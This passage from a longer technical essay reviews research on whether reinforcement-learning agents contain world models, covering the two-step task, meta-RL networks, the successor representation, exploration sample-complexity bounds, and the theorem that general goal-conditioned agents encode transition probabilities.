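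The two-step task can detect whether participants use a model, but they gained almost nothing by using one. Akam and colleagues simulated both strategies with their settings tuned for the highest reward. The model-free learner received payment on 55.8 per cent of trials and the model-based one on 55.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. The transitions and payments are so noisy that knowing the task's structure hardly helps.

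### A network with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave the task to a neural network that they had trained with a model-free algorithm. The network was recurrent, meaning that its activity at each step fed into the next, and its 48 LSTM units were designed to hold information over time. At every step it received its current observation, its last action and the last reward, and it produced probabilities for its next action and an estimate of future reward. The training algorithm was advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that uses the reward estimate as its baseline.

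Their version of the task had only one option in each second-step state. The common transition occurred 80 per cent of the time, and the transition probabilities never changed. One second-step state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and on each trial there was a 2.5 per cent chance that these probabilities would swap. The network trained for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each.

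Wang and colleagues then froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. A Q-learning robot with a frozen table could not learn. The network still adapted whenever the better state changed, so the learning must have happened in its activity, which carried information from one trial to the next. The researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow learning algorithm has produced a second, faster one inside the network.

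In eight separately trained networks, the faster algorithm's choices had the model-based signature, with no sign of the mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour that people show. Wang and colleagues also compared one network's errors in predicting reward with those of a model-based planner and a model-free learner. The planner's errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's, and the part of the learner's errors that was independent of the planner's accounted for practically none.

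In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) had earlier found the same signature with transition probabilities of 75% and 25%. When they removed reward information from their network's input, its performance fell to chance.

These results are strong evidence that the training method does not determine how the trained agent will behave. It is less certain whether the network had learned to plan. The 2016 paper warns that the behaviour has other interpretations, citing Akam and colleagues.

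### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues wanted a version of the task in which planning is worthwhile, partly because animals tend to give up on complicated strategies that bring little extra reward. Their reduced task is much like the one Wang and colleagues used. It has 80/20 transitions, one option per state, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swap every 50 trials. On this task, the model-based learner was rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

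However, the simple model-free learner now also showed the model-based signature, although it took no account of transitions. This happened because rewards by the rare route tend to follow wrong choices. A correct first choice leads to such a reward 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 16 per cent for a wrong choice (0.2 × 0.8). The learner mostly makes wrong choices when it has little preference between the options, so it is likely to switch on the next trial anyway. Researchers can correct for this by including in their analysis whether the previous choice was correct. With this correction, the false signature disappeared in the model-free learner, and the real one shrank by about a third in the model-based learner.

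The correction doesn't help against a model-free learner that has a better description of its situation. Akam and colleagues simulated one called reward-as-cue, which uses how the last trial ended as a signal for what to do next. It learns four responses: choose A after a reward in X or a failure in Y, and choose B after a reward in Y or a failure in X. In the trial worked through above, it would switch to B, just as the planner did. It has learned that B tends to be rewarded after a reward in Y, and it never works out where B leads.

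A more refined version, the latent-state learner, estimates which of the two states is currently the good one. If it starts at 50 per cent for each state and receives a reward in Y, its estimated probability that Y is the good state rises to 80 per cent, and it chooses B. If B then leads to Y and Y gives no reward, the estimate falls back to 50 per cent. Both figures leave out the small chance that the states have just swapped. The learner follows fixed rules, choosing A when X is good and B when Y is good. In the reduced task it earned about as much reward as the planner.

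One test that can help separate these learners from a planner is to look further back than the last trial. The reward-as-cue learner responds only to the most recent result, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier results, with less weight on older ones. Wang and colleagues analysed five trials in this way and report that the pattern excludes a model-free alternative. But the latent-state learner passes this test too. Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner only by fitting both to long simulated records and comparing the fits. They warn that real data, which are shorter and messier, may not allow this.

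Reversing the transitions gives a more decisive test. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design in a two-step task to block such habits. Suppose that Y is the good state and that A now leads there 80 per cent of the time. A learner with the fixed rule "when Y is good, choose B" ends up in X on four trials out of five. A planner that keeps its transition probabilities up to date changes its choice. But there are only four combinations of good state and transition direction, so a learner with enough practice could acquire a response for each, although Akam and colleagues point out that the rule becomes considerably more complicated.

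Akam and colleagues think this problem does not affect most human results, because participants did only about 200 trials and already knew the structure of the task, while these habits take long experience to learn. They are less sure about people who had much more practice. Those people kept making apparently model-based choices while doing a demanding second task, which suggests that the choices had become automatic.

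The objection is much stronger against Wang and colleagues' network, which trained for a million trials with transitions that never changed. Those conditions are ideal for learning a fixed rule. The match with the planner's prediction errors doesn't rule out such a rule, because the planner in that comparison also kept an estimate of which state was good. A latent-state learner with accurate reward estimates would produce nearly the same prediction errors.

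Later work on such networks also fits this reading. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reports that their activity acts as a belief state, a running estimate of facts the agent cannot observe, and suggests that this explains the model-based behaviour. An estimate of which state is good describes the present situation, so it is not a world model by the definition used here, although Akam and colleagues are willing to call it a form of one.

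### Changing the reward and changing the route

A learner can also pass the devaluation test without planning, by storing predictions. In the successor representation, it stores for each state how often it expects to visit each state afterwards, counting sooner visits more than later ones. It computes a state's value by weighting each state's current reward by these predicted visits, so it can update its values as soon as a reward changes, as *Reward Bases* explains. It can learn the predictions with much the same error-correcting rule that a model-free learner uses for values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* therefore presents the successor representation as a way for model-free mechanisms to produce seemingly model-based choices.

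Researchers can tell such a learner from a planner by changing either the rewards or the route. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Suppose pictures 1, 3 and 5 lead to 10 points, and pictures 2, 4 and 6 lead to 1 point. Participants learn to prefer picture 1. They then see only the later part of each sequence, starting from picture 3 or 4, with either the rewards or the route changed. Finally, they choose between pictures 1 and 2, which they have not seen since the change.

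In reward revaluation, the two rewards swap, so picture 5 now brings 1 point and picture 6 brings 10. The learner with stored predictions still expects picture 1 to lead to picture 5. It looks up the new reward for picture 5 and correctly switches to picture 2. A Q-learning agent has stored only a value for starting at picture 1. Nothing in the second phase changes that value, so the agent fails to switch.

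In transition revaluation, the rewards stay where they were but the last pictures swap, so that picture 3 leads to picture 6 and picture 4 leads to picture 5. Picture 2 is again the right choice. The learner with stored predictions has seen that picture 3 now leads to picture 6, but it hasn't passed through picture 1 since the change, so its entry for picture 1 still lists picture 5 and it keeps choosing picture 1. A planner stores each step separately, so it can join the old step from 1 to 3 to the new step from 3 to 6. It finds that picture 1 now leads to 1 point and switches to picture 2.

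Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran such tests on people in 2017 and found that they adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites the result as evidence that people have the difficulty expected from relying on stored predictions. This suggests that a person can respond sensibly to a spoiled reward while still relying on something like a habit, made up of expectations about where things lead.

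The result does not rule out planning, however, because a planner may learn about routes more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a recent study that includes 130 low-risk drinkers, compares people with simulated learners. One of these is a planner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

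In the picture experiment, such a planner would adjust to swapped rewards after viewing each changed sequence once, because its estimates would move to 1.9 points for picture 5 and 9.1 for picture 6. After one viewing of the swapped routes, it would still give picture 3 a 70 per cent chance of leading to picture 5. It would therefore value picture 1 at 7.3 points and picture 2 at only 3.7, and choose wrongly. After a second viewing, the values would be 5.41 and 5.59, and it would choose correctly. A planner can therefore show the same weakness as an agent that relies on stored predictions if the experimenters stop too early.

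Other recent work re-examines the two-step task itself and still finds a mixture of model-based and model-free strategies. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports this mixture in people with alcohol use disorder, with an average model-based weight of 0.63, and finds no link between that weight and the severity of the disorder.

There is more doubt about whether two strategies are enough to describe what people do. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* searches two existing data sets for signs of people repeating a choice regardless of its result, or trying an option to find out more about it. *The choice-wide behavioral association study* first searches the records for informative sequences of choices, without assuming either strategy, and then compares them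 with what each strategy predicts. If people do several things at once, a single weight between two strategies will misdescribe some of their behaviour.

### How little the task requires

A learner that passes the two-step test shows that its choices take account of where actions usually lead. This shows more than high reward on a fixed task would, because the better state keeps changing. But the goal is always to collect the reward, and the only thing that varies is which of two states is more likely to provide it. Wang and colleagues' network has no input for a goal, so nobody can set it the goal of visiting X and then Y, or of reaching whichever state is less likely to give reward.

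An outsider can infer very little about the task from such a learner. If it chooses B whenever Y is the good state, B must lead to Y more often than A does, but the outsider can't tell how much more often, just as they can't tell how slippery the floor is from the corridor robot's choice to go right.

The task is also small enough that an agent can use prepared responses instead of a model. Two responses are enough if only the good state changes, and four if the transitions can also reverse. Each additional fact that could switch between two values would double the number of responses, just as each extra sensor doubles the size of Ginsberg's tables.

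## What it costs to serve one goal, many goals and every goal

The two-step task has a single fixed goal. Learning theorists have worked out how much more memory and experience an agent needs when it must serve more goals, and how much larger a network it needs to hold the finished policy.

### Memory

In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a Q-table has 100 × 4 = 400 entries, while a transition function has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000. An agent that serves a single reward can therefore use a hundredth of the memory of a full model.

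The saving disappears if people can send the agent to any of the 100 states. With a separate Q-table for each destination, it stores 100 × 400 = 40,000 numbers, as many as the transition function has.

In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl and Li (2006) define an algorithm as model-free if its memory grows more slowly than S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They admit that it is hard to draw a firm line between model-free and model-based algorithms, and call their definition "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". Q-learning with one table qualifies, because its memory grows with SA. A robot with a table for every destination does not, even if it learned each table by ordinary Q-learning and never predicted a next state. By this definition, an agent with enough memory to hold a model is not model-free, even if it has no model.

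### One reward

Before 2006, nobody knew whether learning to act well takes as much experience as learning how the environment works. In an environment with S states and A actions, the best upper bound on the experience any algorithm needed grew with S²A, roughly the number of bits needed to write down the whole environment, while the known lower bound grew only with SA.

Strehl and Li closed this gap with Delayed Q-learning. The algorithm starts every entry of its Q-table at the highest possible value and always takes the action with the largest entry, so it tends to choose actions it has not yet tried. It reconsiders an entry only after a fixed number of new tries, and lowers it only if the average result was clearly worse than expected. Strehl and Li proved that the number of steps on which this agent acts noticeably worse than the best possible agent grows with SA. The agent can therefore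 learn to act well long before there is enough data to estimate all the transition probabilities.

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved a much better guarantee for an algorithm closer to ordinary Q-learning. Each trial lasts H steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step. The agent adds a bonus to the value of each action, and the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action. It also updates its value estimates by larger amounts than a plain average would. When H is 20, the tenth visit moves an estimate 70 per cent of the way to its new target, compared with 10 per cent for a plain average. These larger updates quickly reduce the influence of early targets, which came from poor estimates.

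After T steps in total, the regret of this agent is at most about √(H³SAT). Such rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, so numbers computed from them are useful only for comparison. No algorithm can guarantee less than √(H²SAT), which the best model-based algorithms achieve. The difference is a factor of √H, which is about 4.5 for trials of 20 steps and does not depend on the number of states. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) note in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that a later model-free algorithm removes this factor, apart from terms that matter less as T grows.

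The result depends on how the agent explores. Many practical systems explore by occasionally taking a random action. Jin and colleagues show that the regret of Q-learning with this kind of exploration can grow to about A^(H/2), which is over a million for 4 actions and 20 steps. Even the good guarantees are loose, because they must hold in the worst possible environment. For the simpler of the two versions they analyse, Jin and colleagues give a bound of √(H⁴SAT). With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per trial, this bound is more than the agent could lose until it has taken 64 million steps.

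A regret bound also gives the number of trials an agent needs to find a good policy. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) has the agent keep every policy it used in K trials and pick one at random. The expected shortfall of that policy is the total regret divided by K. The total grows only with the square root of K, so the shortfall shrinks as K rises. About H⁴SA/ε² trials are enough to reduce it to ε.

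All these results assume an agent that can keep a table. A robot with a camera can receive far too many different images for that, and Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, argue that a definition based on memory is uninformative for such agents. They define a model-free algorithm as one that never receives the image itself, only the numbers that a given set of functions assigns to it. The functions can be candidate Q-functions, candidate policies or both. If every function assigns the same numbers to two images, the algorithm can't distinguish them. With a table, the algorithm can work out the state from the numbers, so the definition excludes nothing.

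In larger environments, a learner without the lost information can need far more trials. Sun and colleagues built a family of environments whose state has H variables, each depending on only one variable from the step before. A model-based learner given the family finds a good policy in a number of trials that grows as a power of H. A model-free learner given only the optimal Q-functions and policies of the same environments needs about 2^H trials, which is over a million for H = 20. With far fewer trials, in at least one of the environments it has a one in three chance of falling short of the best policy by more than half of the largest possible reward.

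Sun and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the model-based learner because its list of candidates must include the true environment. They also show that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and remove the gap. A large neural network that reads the raw image can represent a much richer set of functions than the one in their proof, so the result doesn't show that such a network would fail.

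### A fixed list of rewards

Zhang and colleagues studied a learner that explores before it has any task. It first runs a number of trials without reward and records them. It then receives N tasks, each of which attaches rewards to the recorded steps, and must find a good policy for every task without going back to the environment.

The UCBZero algorithm explores by Q-learning with every reward set to zero, leaving only the exploration bonus. Its table therefore estimates how much unfamiliar territory each action leads to, and the learner picks the action with the largest estimate. Afterwards, it goes through its recorded experience once for each task and updates an ordinary Q-table with that task's rewards. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities in either phase.

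UCBZero needs at most about log(N)H⁵SA/ε² trials to come within ε of the best policy on all N tasks. Running Q-learning separately on each task would take N times as many trials as a single task. With 100 states (S), 4 actions (A), 20 steps (H), a trillion trials and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the full logarithmic factor is about 41 for one task and 48 for a thousand, so learning a thousand tasks takes only about a sixth more trials than learning one. Zhang and colleagues also proved that some dependence on log(N) is unavoidable in their setting, because the learner has to estimate N sets of noisy rewards.

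A model-free learner can therefore serve a long list of goals, but the record of its experience contains more information than its Q-tables. Zhang and colleagues prove that UCBZero tries every action in every reachable state often enough for someone to estimate each transition probability from this record, though less accurately for states that are hard to reach. The learner has no explicit world model, but an engineer could build one by counting the transitions in the record, which is in effect a replay buffer.

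### Every reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that has no list of rewards in advance. After exploring, it must be ready for any reward, including one that an adversary designs to exploit its mistakes. For each state, it first learns policies that reach that state as often as possible. It uses these policies to collect data, counts the transitions, and plans with the counts whenever someone gives it a reward. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, since they hardly affect the total reward.

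This learner needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² trials. Jin and colleagues also proved that any learner needs at least about H²S²A/ε² trials to prepare for every reward, compared with about H²SA/ε² for a single reward. With 100 states, preparing for every reward thus takes up to 100 times as many trials as preparing for one.

The extra factor arises because errors that usually cancel no longer do so. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms, each with probability 0.01, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. Its estimate for each room will typically be wrong by about 0.001. If a task chosen in advance gives a reward of 1 in 50 of the rooms, the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, and the learner's estimate of the action's value is off by about 0.004 on average. An adversary who has seen the estimates can instead put the reward in the rooms whose probability the learner has overestimated.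 The errors then add up to about 0.04, ten times as much. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of tries, the learner needs 100 times as many tries, a factor equal to the number of rooms, to bring the error back to 0.004.

In the simplest version of the formal proof, the learner starts in one state, from which each action leads to many possible end states with nearly equal but unknown probabilities. The learner has to produce good policies for an enormous number of rewards, each valuing the end states differently. Jin and colleagues show that decoding these policies yields enough information to distinguish exponentially many candidate transition functions, so the learner must have gathered that much information by exploring. They then place many such starting states at the tips of a branching tree. Because a reward can favour visiting any one of them, the learner must know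 the probabilities at each, which adds the second factor of S. The 2025 theorem on general agents also recovers transition probabilities from policies, but it applies to a finished agent, regardless of how that agent learned.

This argument is consistent with the logarithmic growth for a fixed list because it needs a number of rewards that grows exponentially with S. The logarithm of 2^100 is about 69, so when S is 100, a list that long multiplies the number of trials by nearly another factor of S. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to extend UCBZero to every reward. Two rewards that differ very little have nearly the same good policies, so the learner only has to prepare for a fine grid of rewards. The grid has exponentially many points, which leads to a guarantee of about H⁶S²A²/ε² trials. Even this most demanding standard therefore doesn't require an explicit model, though the learner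 must gather enough experience to build one.

In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) give the current rates for environments whose transition probabilities may change from one step of a trial to the next. They prove that the best known guarantee for every reward, which dates from 2021, cannot be improved by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

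| Rewards the learner must be ready for | Trials needed | Factor due to states and actions (S = 100, A = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | H³SA/ε² | 400 |
| Any reward from a list of moderate size | H³SA/ε² | 400 |
| Every possible reward | H³S²A/ε² | 40,000 |

The last column contains the sizes of a Q-table and a transition function.

An agent needs no more data for a list of rewards than for one reward only when ε is very small, because the guarantee for a list has another term that the table omits. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this term dominates the best earlier guarantee (2024) unless ε is below about 2 trillionths. The algorithm of Ridel and Cohen raises that threshold to 0.0005. When ε is a more ordinary 0.1, out of a possible total reward of 20, researchers have not proved a better rate for a list than for every reward.

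### From goal values back to the dynamics

The bounds on exploration concern a learner's experience. The values it learns can also contain the dynamics, and in the simplest case the values and the dynamics are the same numbers.

Suppose that an agent has a Q-table for every goal state g, with a reward of 1 for arriving in g. If the discount factor is 0, only the next step counts, so

Q_g(s,a) = P(g|s,a).

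In the slippery corridor, the entry for going right from room 2 is 0.8 when the goal is room 3 and 0.2 when the goal is room 2. Both values are transition probabilities, as are all 40,000 goal values in the larger environment, which has 40,000 transition probabilities.

An agent with a discount factor of 0 can't pursue anything more than one step away. For longer horizons, the calculation is easiest with the successor representation. Take an agent with a fixed policy, and let the matrix P hold the probability of going from each state to each other state in one step under that policy. The entry M(s,g) of the successor representation is the discounted number of visits to g that the agent can expect when it starts in s, including the present moment. This is also the value of s when the only reward is 1 for each step in g, so each column of M is the value function for one goal. Adding up the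 visits at every future step gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Anyone who knows M and γ can reverse the calculation:

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.8 and moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.4. The rows of P are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The rows of I − γP are (0.6, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.7), and inverting it gives M, with rows (1.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 1.5). An outsider who has only M inverts it, subtracts the result from I to get rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), and divides by 0.5 to recover the original probabilities.

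This recovers the movements under one policy, averaged over the actions the policy takes. To recover the effect of a single action, the outsider needs that action's value for each goal. Suppose another action in state 1 always leads to state 2, after which the agent returns to its usual policy. Its values for the two goals are 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Subtracting the 1 and 0 for the present visit and dividing by 0.5 leaves (0.5, 1.5). Multiplying this row by M⁻¹ gives (0, 1), which means the action leads to state 2 with certainty.

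Agents usually follow a different policy for each goal, but the optimal values for each goal still give one linear equation for the unknown probabilities of each action's outcomes. There are as many equations as unknown probabilities, so they determine the dynamics unless some of the equations are redundant.

A learner can have this information without using it. In the picture experiment, the learner with stored predictions failed when the route changed, although its table contained enough information to work out every step of the old route. If it had recovered P, corrected the row for the changed picture and recomputed M, it would have chosen correctly. An outsider can therefore recover a world model from a successor representation, but the agent itself may only ever multiply the entries by rewards.

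Recovery also becomes unreliable when the values are approximate and the horizon is long. In the two-state example, suppose the agent underestimates the first entry of M by 5 per cent. With γ at 0.5, the recovered probability of staying in state 1 drops from 0.8 to 0.73, which is still useful. With γ at 0.99, the correct M has rows (67.2, 32.8) and (65.6, 34.4). The rows are nearly equal because the starting state hardly matters over a long horizon, and the information about single steps is in the small difference between them. The same 5 per cent error now yields "probabilities" of 1.33 and −0.28 for the transitions from state 2. An agent's long-term values can therefore be accurate enough for many purposes but useless for this calculation. The calculation also needs the values themselves, so recovering a model from choices alone requires a different argument.

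### Simple dynamics and complicated policies

Counting table entries ignores any patterns among them. A neural network can store a regular table using far fewer numbers than the table has entries, and Chapman argued that a circuit could do the same for a universal plan. The size of an agent therefore depends on how complicated its policy is, and in some environments the policy is much more complicated than the dynamics.

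Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed an environment of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a number between 0 and 1. Both actions double the number and drop any whole part, and action 1 also adds a small amount, 2^(−H), where H measures how far ahead rewards still matter. The agent earns a reward of about 1 whenever the number is at least one half.

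The best policy is easiest to see with the state written in binary. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the agent earns the reward when the first digit is 1. Let H be 4, and let the state be 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110, while action 1 also adds 1 in the fourth place and leads to 0.0111. That added digit will reach the first place three steps later and earn a reward, so the agent should choose action 1. If the fifth digit of the original state had been 1, it would have moved into the fourth place anyway, and action 0 would have been better.

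The rule is to choose action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0. This digit flips repeatedly as the state goes from 0 to 1, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and more than 2 million for H = 20. But the graph of the dynamics needs at most three straight lines per action, whatever the value of H. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92 per cent of the best possible reward, even if it is only approximately optimal, needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent such a policy.

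An agent that plans with the dynamics doesn't need to store this policy, because it works out each action when it needs it. An agent such as Dyna, which uses a model only to train its policy, still has to store the policy. But planning takes computation, since an agent that checks every sequence of k actions must consider 2^k of them.

Such environments also turn up by chance. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments whose dynamics had at most four pieces, and 8.6 per cent of them had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the generator to produce more fluctuation, 68.7 per cent had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

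They then trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on an environment whose optimal policy had 765 pieces. DQN did not find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million trials, but adding three steps of planning to its learned values produced one. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity. Limited capacity explains why the network could not represent the exact optimal Q-function, which had about 40,000 pieces. But a network that wide can represent more than 16,000 pieces, far more than the policy's 765, so training must have been part of the difficulty.

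Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the model is the easiest to represent, the optimal policy is harder and the optimal value function is hardest. They built environments around problems whose difficulty computer scientists already understand. In one type, the environment displays a logical formula, and the agent sets its variables to true or false and earns a reward if the formula comes out true. The effect of each action is simple to describe. But the agent can choose its first action well only if it knows which settings can still make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding that out. In their environments of this type, a small network with a fixed number of layers can represent the model but neither the optimal policy nor the optimal value function.

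The problem of computing a logic circuit's output shows how a policy can be simpler than its value function. An agent that has to evaluate the circuit one gate at a time always knows what to do next, so its policy is simple. To know the value of its position, however, it must know the final output in advance, which requires working through the whole circuit. A neural network with a fixed number of layers can represent the model and the policy here, but not the value function.

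This ranking is a good reason to learn a model when the rules are simple but their consequences are complex. The problem can remain hard even with a model, because a planner that knows the rules of the formula game still has to solve the formula.

### Outside the worst case

Regularities in ordinary tasks can reduce all of these requirements. If the 100 states form an empty 10 by 10 grid, a single rule, moving closer to the goal at each step, works for all 100 destinations. The 40,000 transition probabilities also reduce to a single rule, so the two tables being the same size doesn't show which would be smaller in a trained network.

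*Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng and Liang, 2023) studies one general form of structure, in which a short list of hidden features determines the transition probabilities. Its algorithm explores without rewards, and it finds near-optimal policies and estimates the dynamics accurately. But the algorithm is model-based, so this does not show that a model-free one would also learn the dynamics.

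A problem's structure can also make the policy simpler than the model, instead of the reverse. Dong and colleagues note that the dynamics may be far more complicated than the Q-function if much of the state doesn't affect reward. For example, if a corridor robot's camera faces a window, the robot would have to predict the traffic outside to predict its next image, but it can reach the charger without predicting the traffic.

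The bounds for every reward also set a standard that few practical agents have to meet, because they cover rewards that nobody would choose except to exploit a learner's errors. An agent that does well on most of the goals people set, and badly on a few, could need much less experience, and its policies would narrow down the possible dynamics less.

The results on size mostly concern networks with a fixed number of layers. The policy in the doubling environment only has to read one binary digit, which a network with enough layers can do by repeating a simple step. Dong and colleagues tried a deep design of this sort, which imitates planning, and found it hard to train even on a toy problem. But they also looked for realistic tasks whose optimal Q-function a sufficiently large network could not represent, and found none. With enough experience, a model-free algorithm matched the best known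 performance on every task they tried: a simulated humanoid that has to reach different goals, a robot hand that turns a cube, and a set of robot-arm tasks. Planning reduced the experience the algorithm needed but did not improve its final performance.

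## The proof that general agents contain a world model

Anyone who knows an agent's values for enough goals can compute the environment's dynamics from them, but many agents don't store or reveal these values. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that the agent's choices can be enough to compute the dynamics.

The proof's method resembles a way of finding out what odds a gambler believes in. A tester offers two bets, such as "at most two wins in ten games" and "more than two wins", and moves the dividing line until the gambler switches bets. The proof uses goals instead of bets. A gambler's choices reveal only beliefs, which may be wrong, but the theorem assumes that the agent's choices succeed nearly as often as the best possible choices, so the line at which the agent switches depends on the real probability.

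### The environment and the agent

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function or discount factor, because the agent receives goals instead. In the conference poster for *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues require the environment to be finite, to have fixed transition probabilities, and to let an agent get from any state to any other. The proof also assumes the agent always observes the state and has at least two actions.

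In a finite environment, the outsider can test the transitions one by one. Because the probabilities never change, ten attempts at the same action in the same state are like ten tosses of the same coin. The agent can always go back for another attempt because every state can be reached from every other. An environment where a robot could fall down a staircase and never get up again would not meet this condition.

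The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, and it may use its whole history to choose an action because it has to track which parts of the goal it has achieved. The policy must be deterministic, so that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. An outsider can therefore learn how the agent responds to that goal from a single choice. The theorem assumes nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that randomise or can't fully observe the state.

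The slippery corridor meets the conditions if reaching room 3 no longer ends the trial. Suppose the floor in room 2 has become much more slippery, so that driving right from there takes the robot to room 3 with probability only 0.3. An outsider who can give the robot goals, but can't see the floor or the robot's program, wants to find this probability.

### The goal language

Richens and colleagues express goals in linear temporal logic, a notation that computer scientists use to specify how a system should behave over time. Each basic goal has a set of acceptable states and actions, which the agent must reach now, at the next time step, or eventually, with no deadline.

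In a sequence, the agent gets only one chance at a "next" sub-goal. For example, in "eventually drive right from room 2, and next be in room 3", the robot completes the first sub-goal the first time it drives right from room 2. If it slips on that attempt, the whole sequence fails and it can't try again. The proof needs this rule because a robot that could keep trying would be certain to succeed on any floor it had some chance of crossing, so its chance of success couldn't be used to work out how slippery the floor was.

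Richens and colleagues illustrate a goal with alternatives using a cleaning robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. Each order is a separate sequence of three sub-goals, so the whole goal has a depth of 3.

These elements produce an enormous number of goals. The corridor has three rooms and two actions, which make six state-action pairs and 64 possible sets of pairs. With three choices of time, there are 192 basic goals and 36,864 sequences of two basic goals, and any collection of these sequences can serve as a list of alternatives. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

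### The bound on the error

The theorem applies to any agent whose chance of success on each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

For n greater than 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals (larger n) or gets closer to the best possible performance (smaller δ). The proof also gives a procedure for computing the estimate from the policy alone.

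### Offering the robot two bets

The outsider picks one transition and a number of attempts, N. Here the transition is driving right from room 2 and arriving in room 3, and N is 10. The robot starts in room 1 and receives a goal with two alternatives:

- Drive left first. Then, in ten attempts to drive right from room 2, arrive in room 3 at most k times.
- Drive right first. Then, in ten attempts to drive right from room 2, arrive in room 3 more than k times.

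The first move only records which alternative the robot has chosen. Neither move counts as an attempt, because the robot makes it in room 1.

The goal language cannot directly express "at most k times", so the outsider lists every acceptable order of successes and failures as a separate sequence. Ten attempts have 2^10, or 1,024, possible orders, and k determines which of the two alternatives each order belongs to. Each sequence begins with the first move, followed by two sub-goals per attempt, one for driving right from room 2 and one for where the robot must be at the next step. A sequence with N attempts therefore has a depth of 2N + 1, which is 21 for ten attempts.

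After its first move, the robot can't improve its odds. It has to return to room 2 after each attempt, but it has unlimited time to do so. From every room, some route leads back to room 2 with a probability above zero, so a robot that tries again whenever it slips is certain to get there eventually.

To show that no cleverer policy exists, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to the starting point of the next attempt. An additional action can't reduce the best achievable chance of success. With this action the return trips no longer matter, and the robot's success depends only on the ten attempts. The chance of exactly r arrivals is then given by the binomial distribution,

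N! / (r!(N − r)!) × P^r × (1 − P)^(N − r),

which also describes the number of heads in N tosses of a weighted coin. A robot without the imaginary action can do equally well by driving back, so this is the best achievable chance in the real corridor too.

For P = 0.3 and ten attempts, the two alternatives have these chances:

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k arrivals | Choice of an optimal robot |
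|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | more than k |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than k |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than k |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most k |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most k |

An optimal robot drives right first when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left first when k is 3 or more. The outsider sees it switch at k = 3, divides 3 by the ten attempts and gets 0.3, the true probability.

This works because the switch happens at the median of the distribution, the number with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The median of a binomial distribution is always within 1 of its mean, NP, so for an optimal agent k/N is within 1/N of P. The estimate was exact here because NP is a whole number. If the outsider knew only that an optimal robot had switched at 3, they could conclude that P was between about 0.26 and 0.36.

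The robot never has to carry out any of these goals, because the outsider needs only the robot's first move for each k tested. The outsider can find the switch by repeatedly halving the range of k, which takes about ten questions even for 1,000 attempts. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

### When the agent makes mistakes

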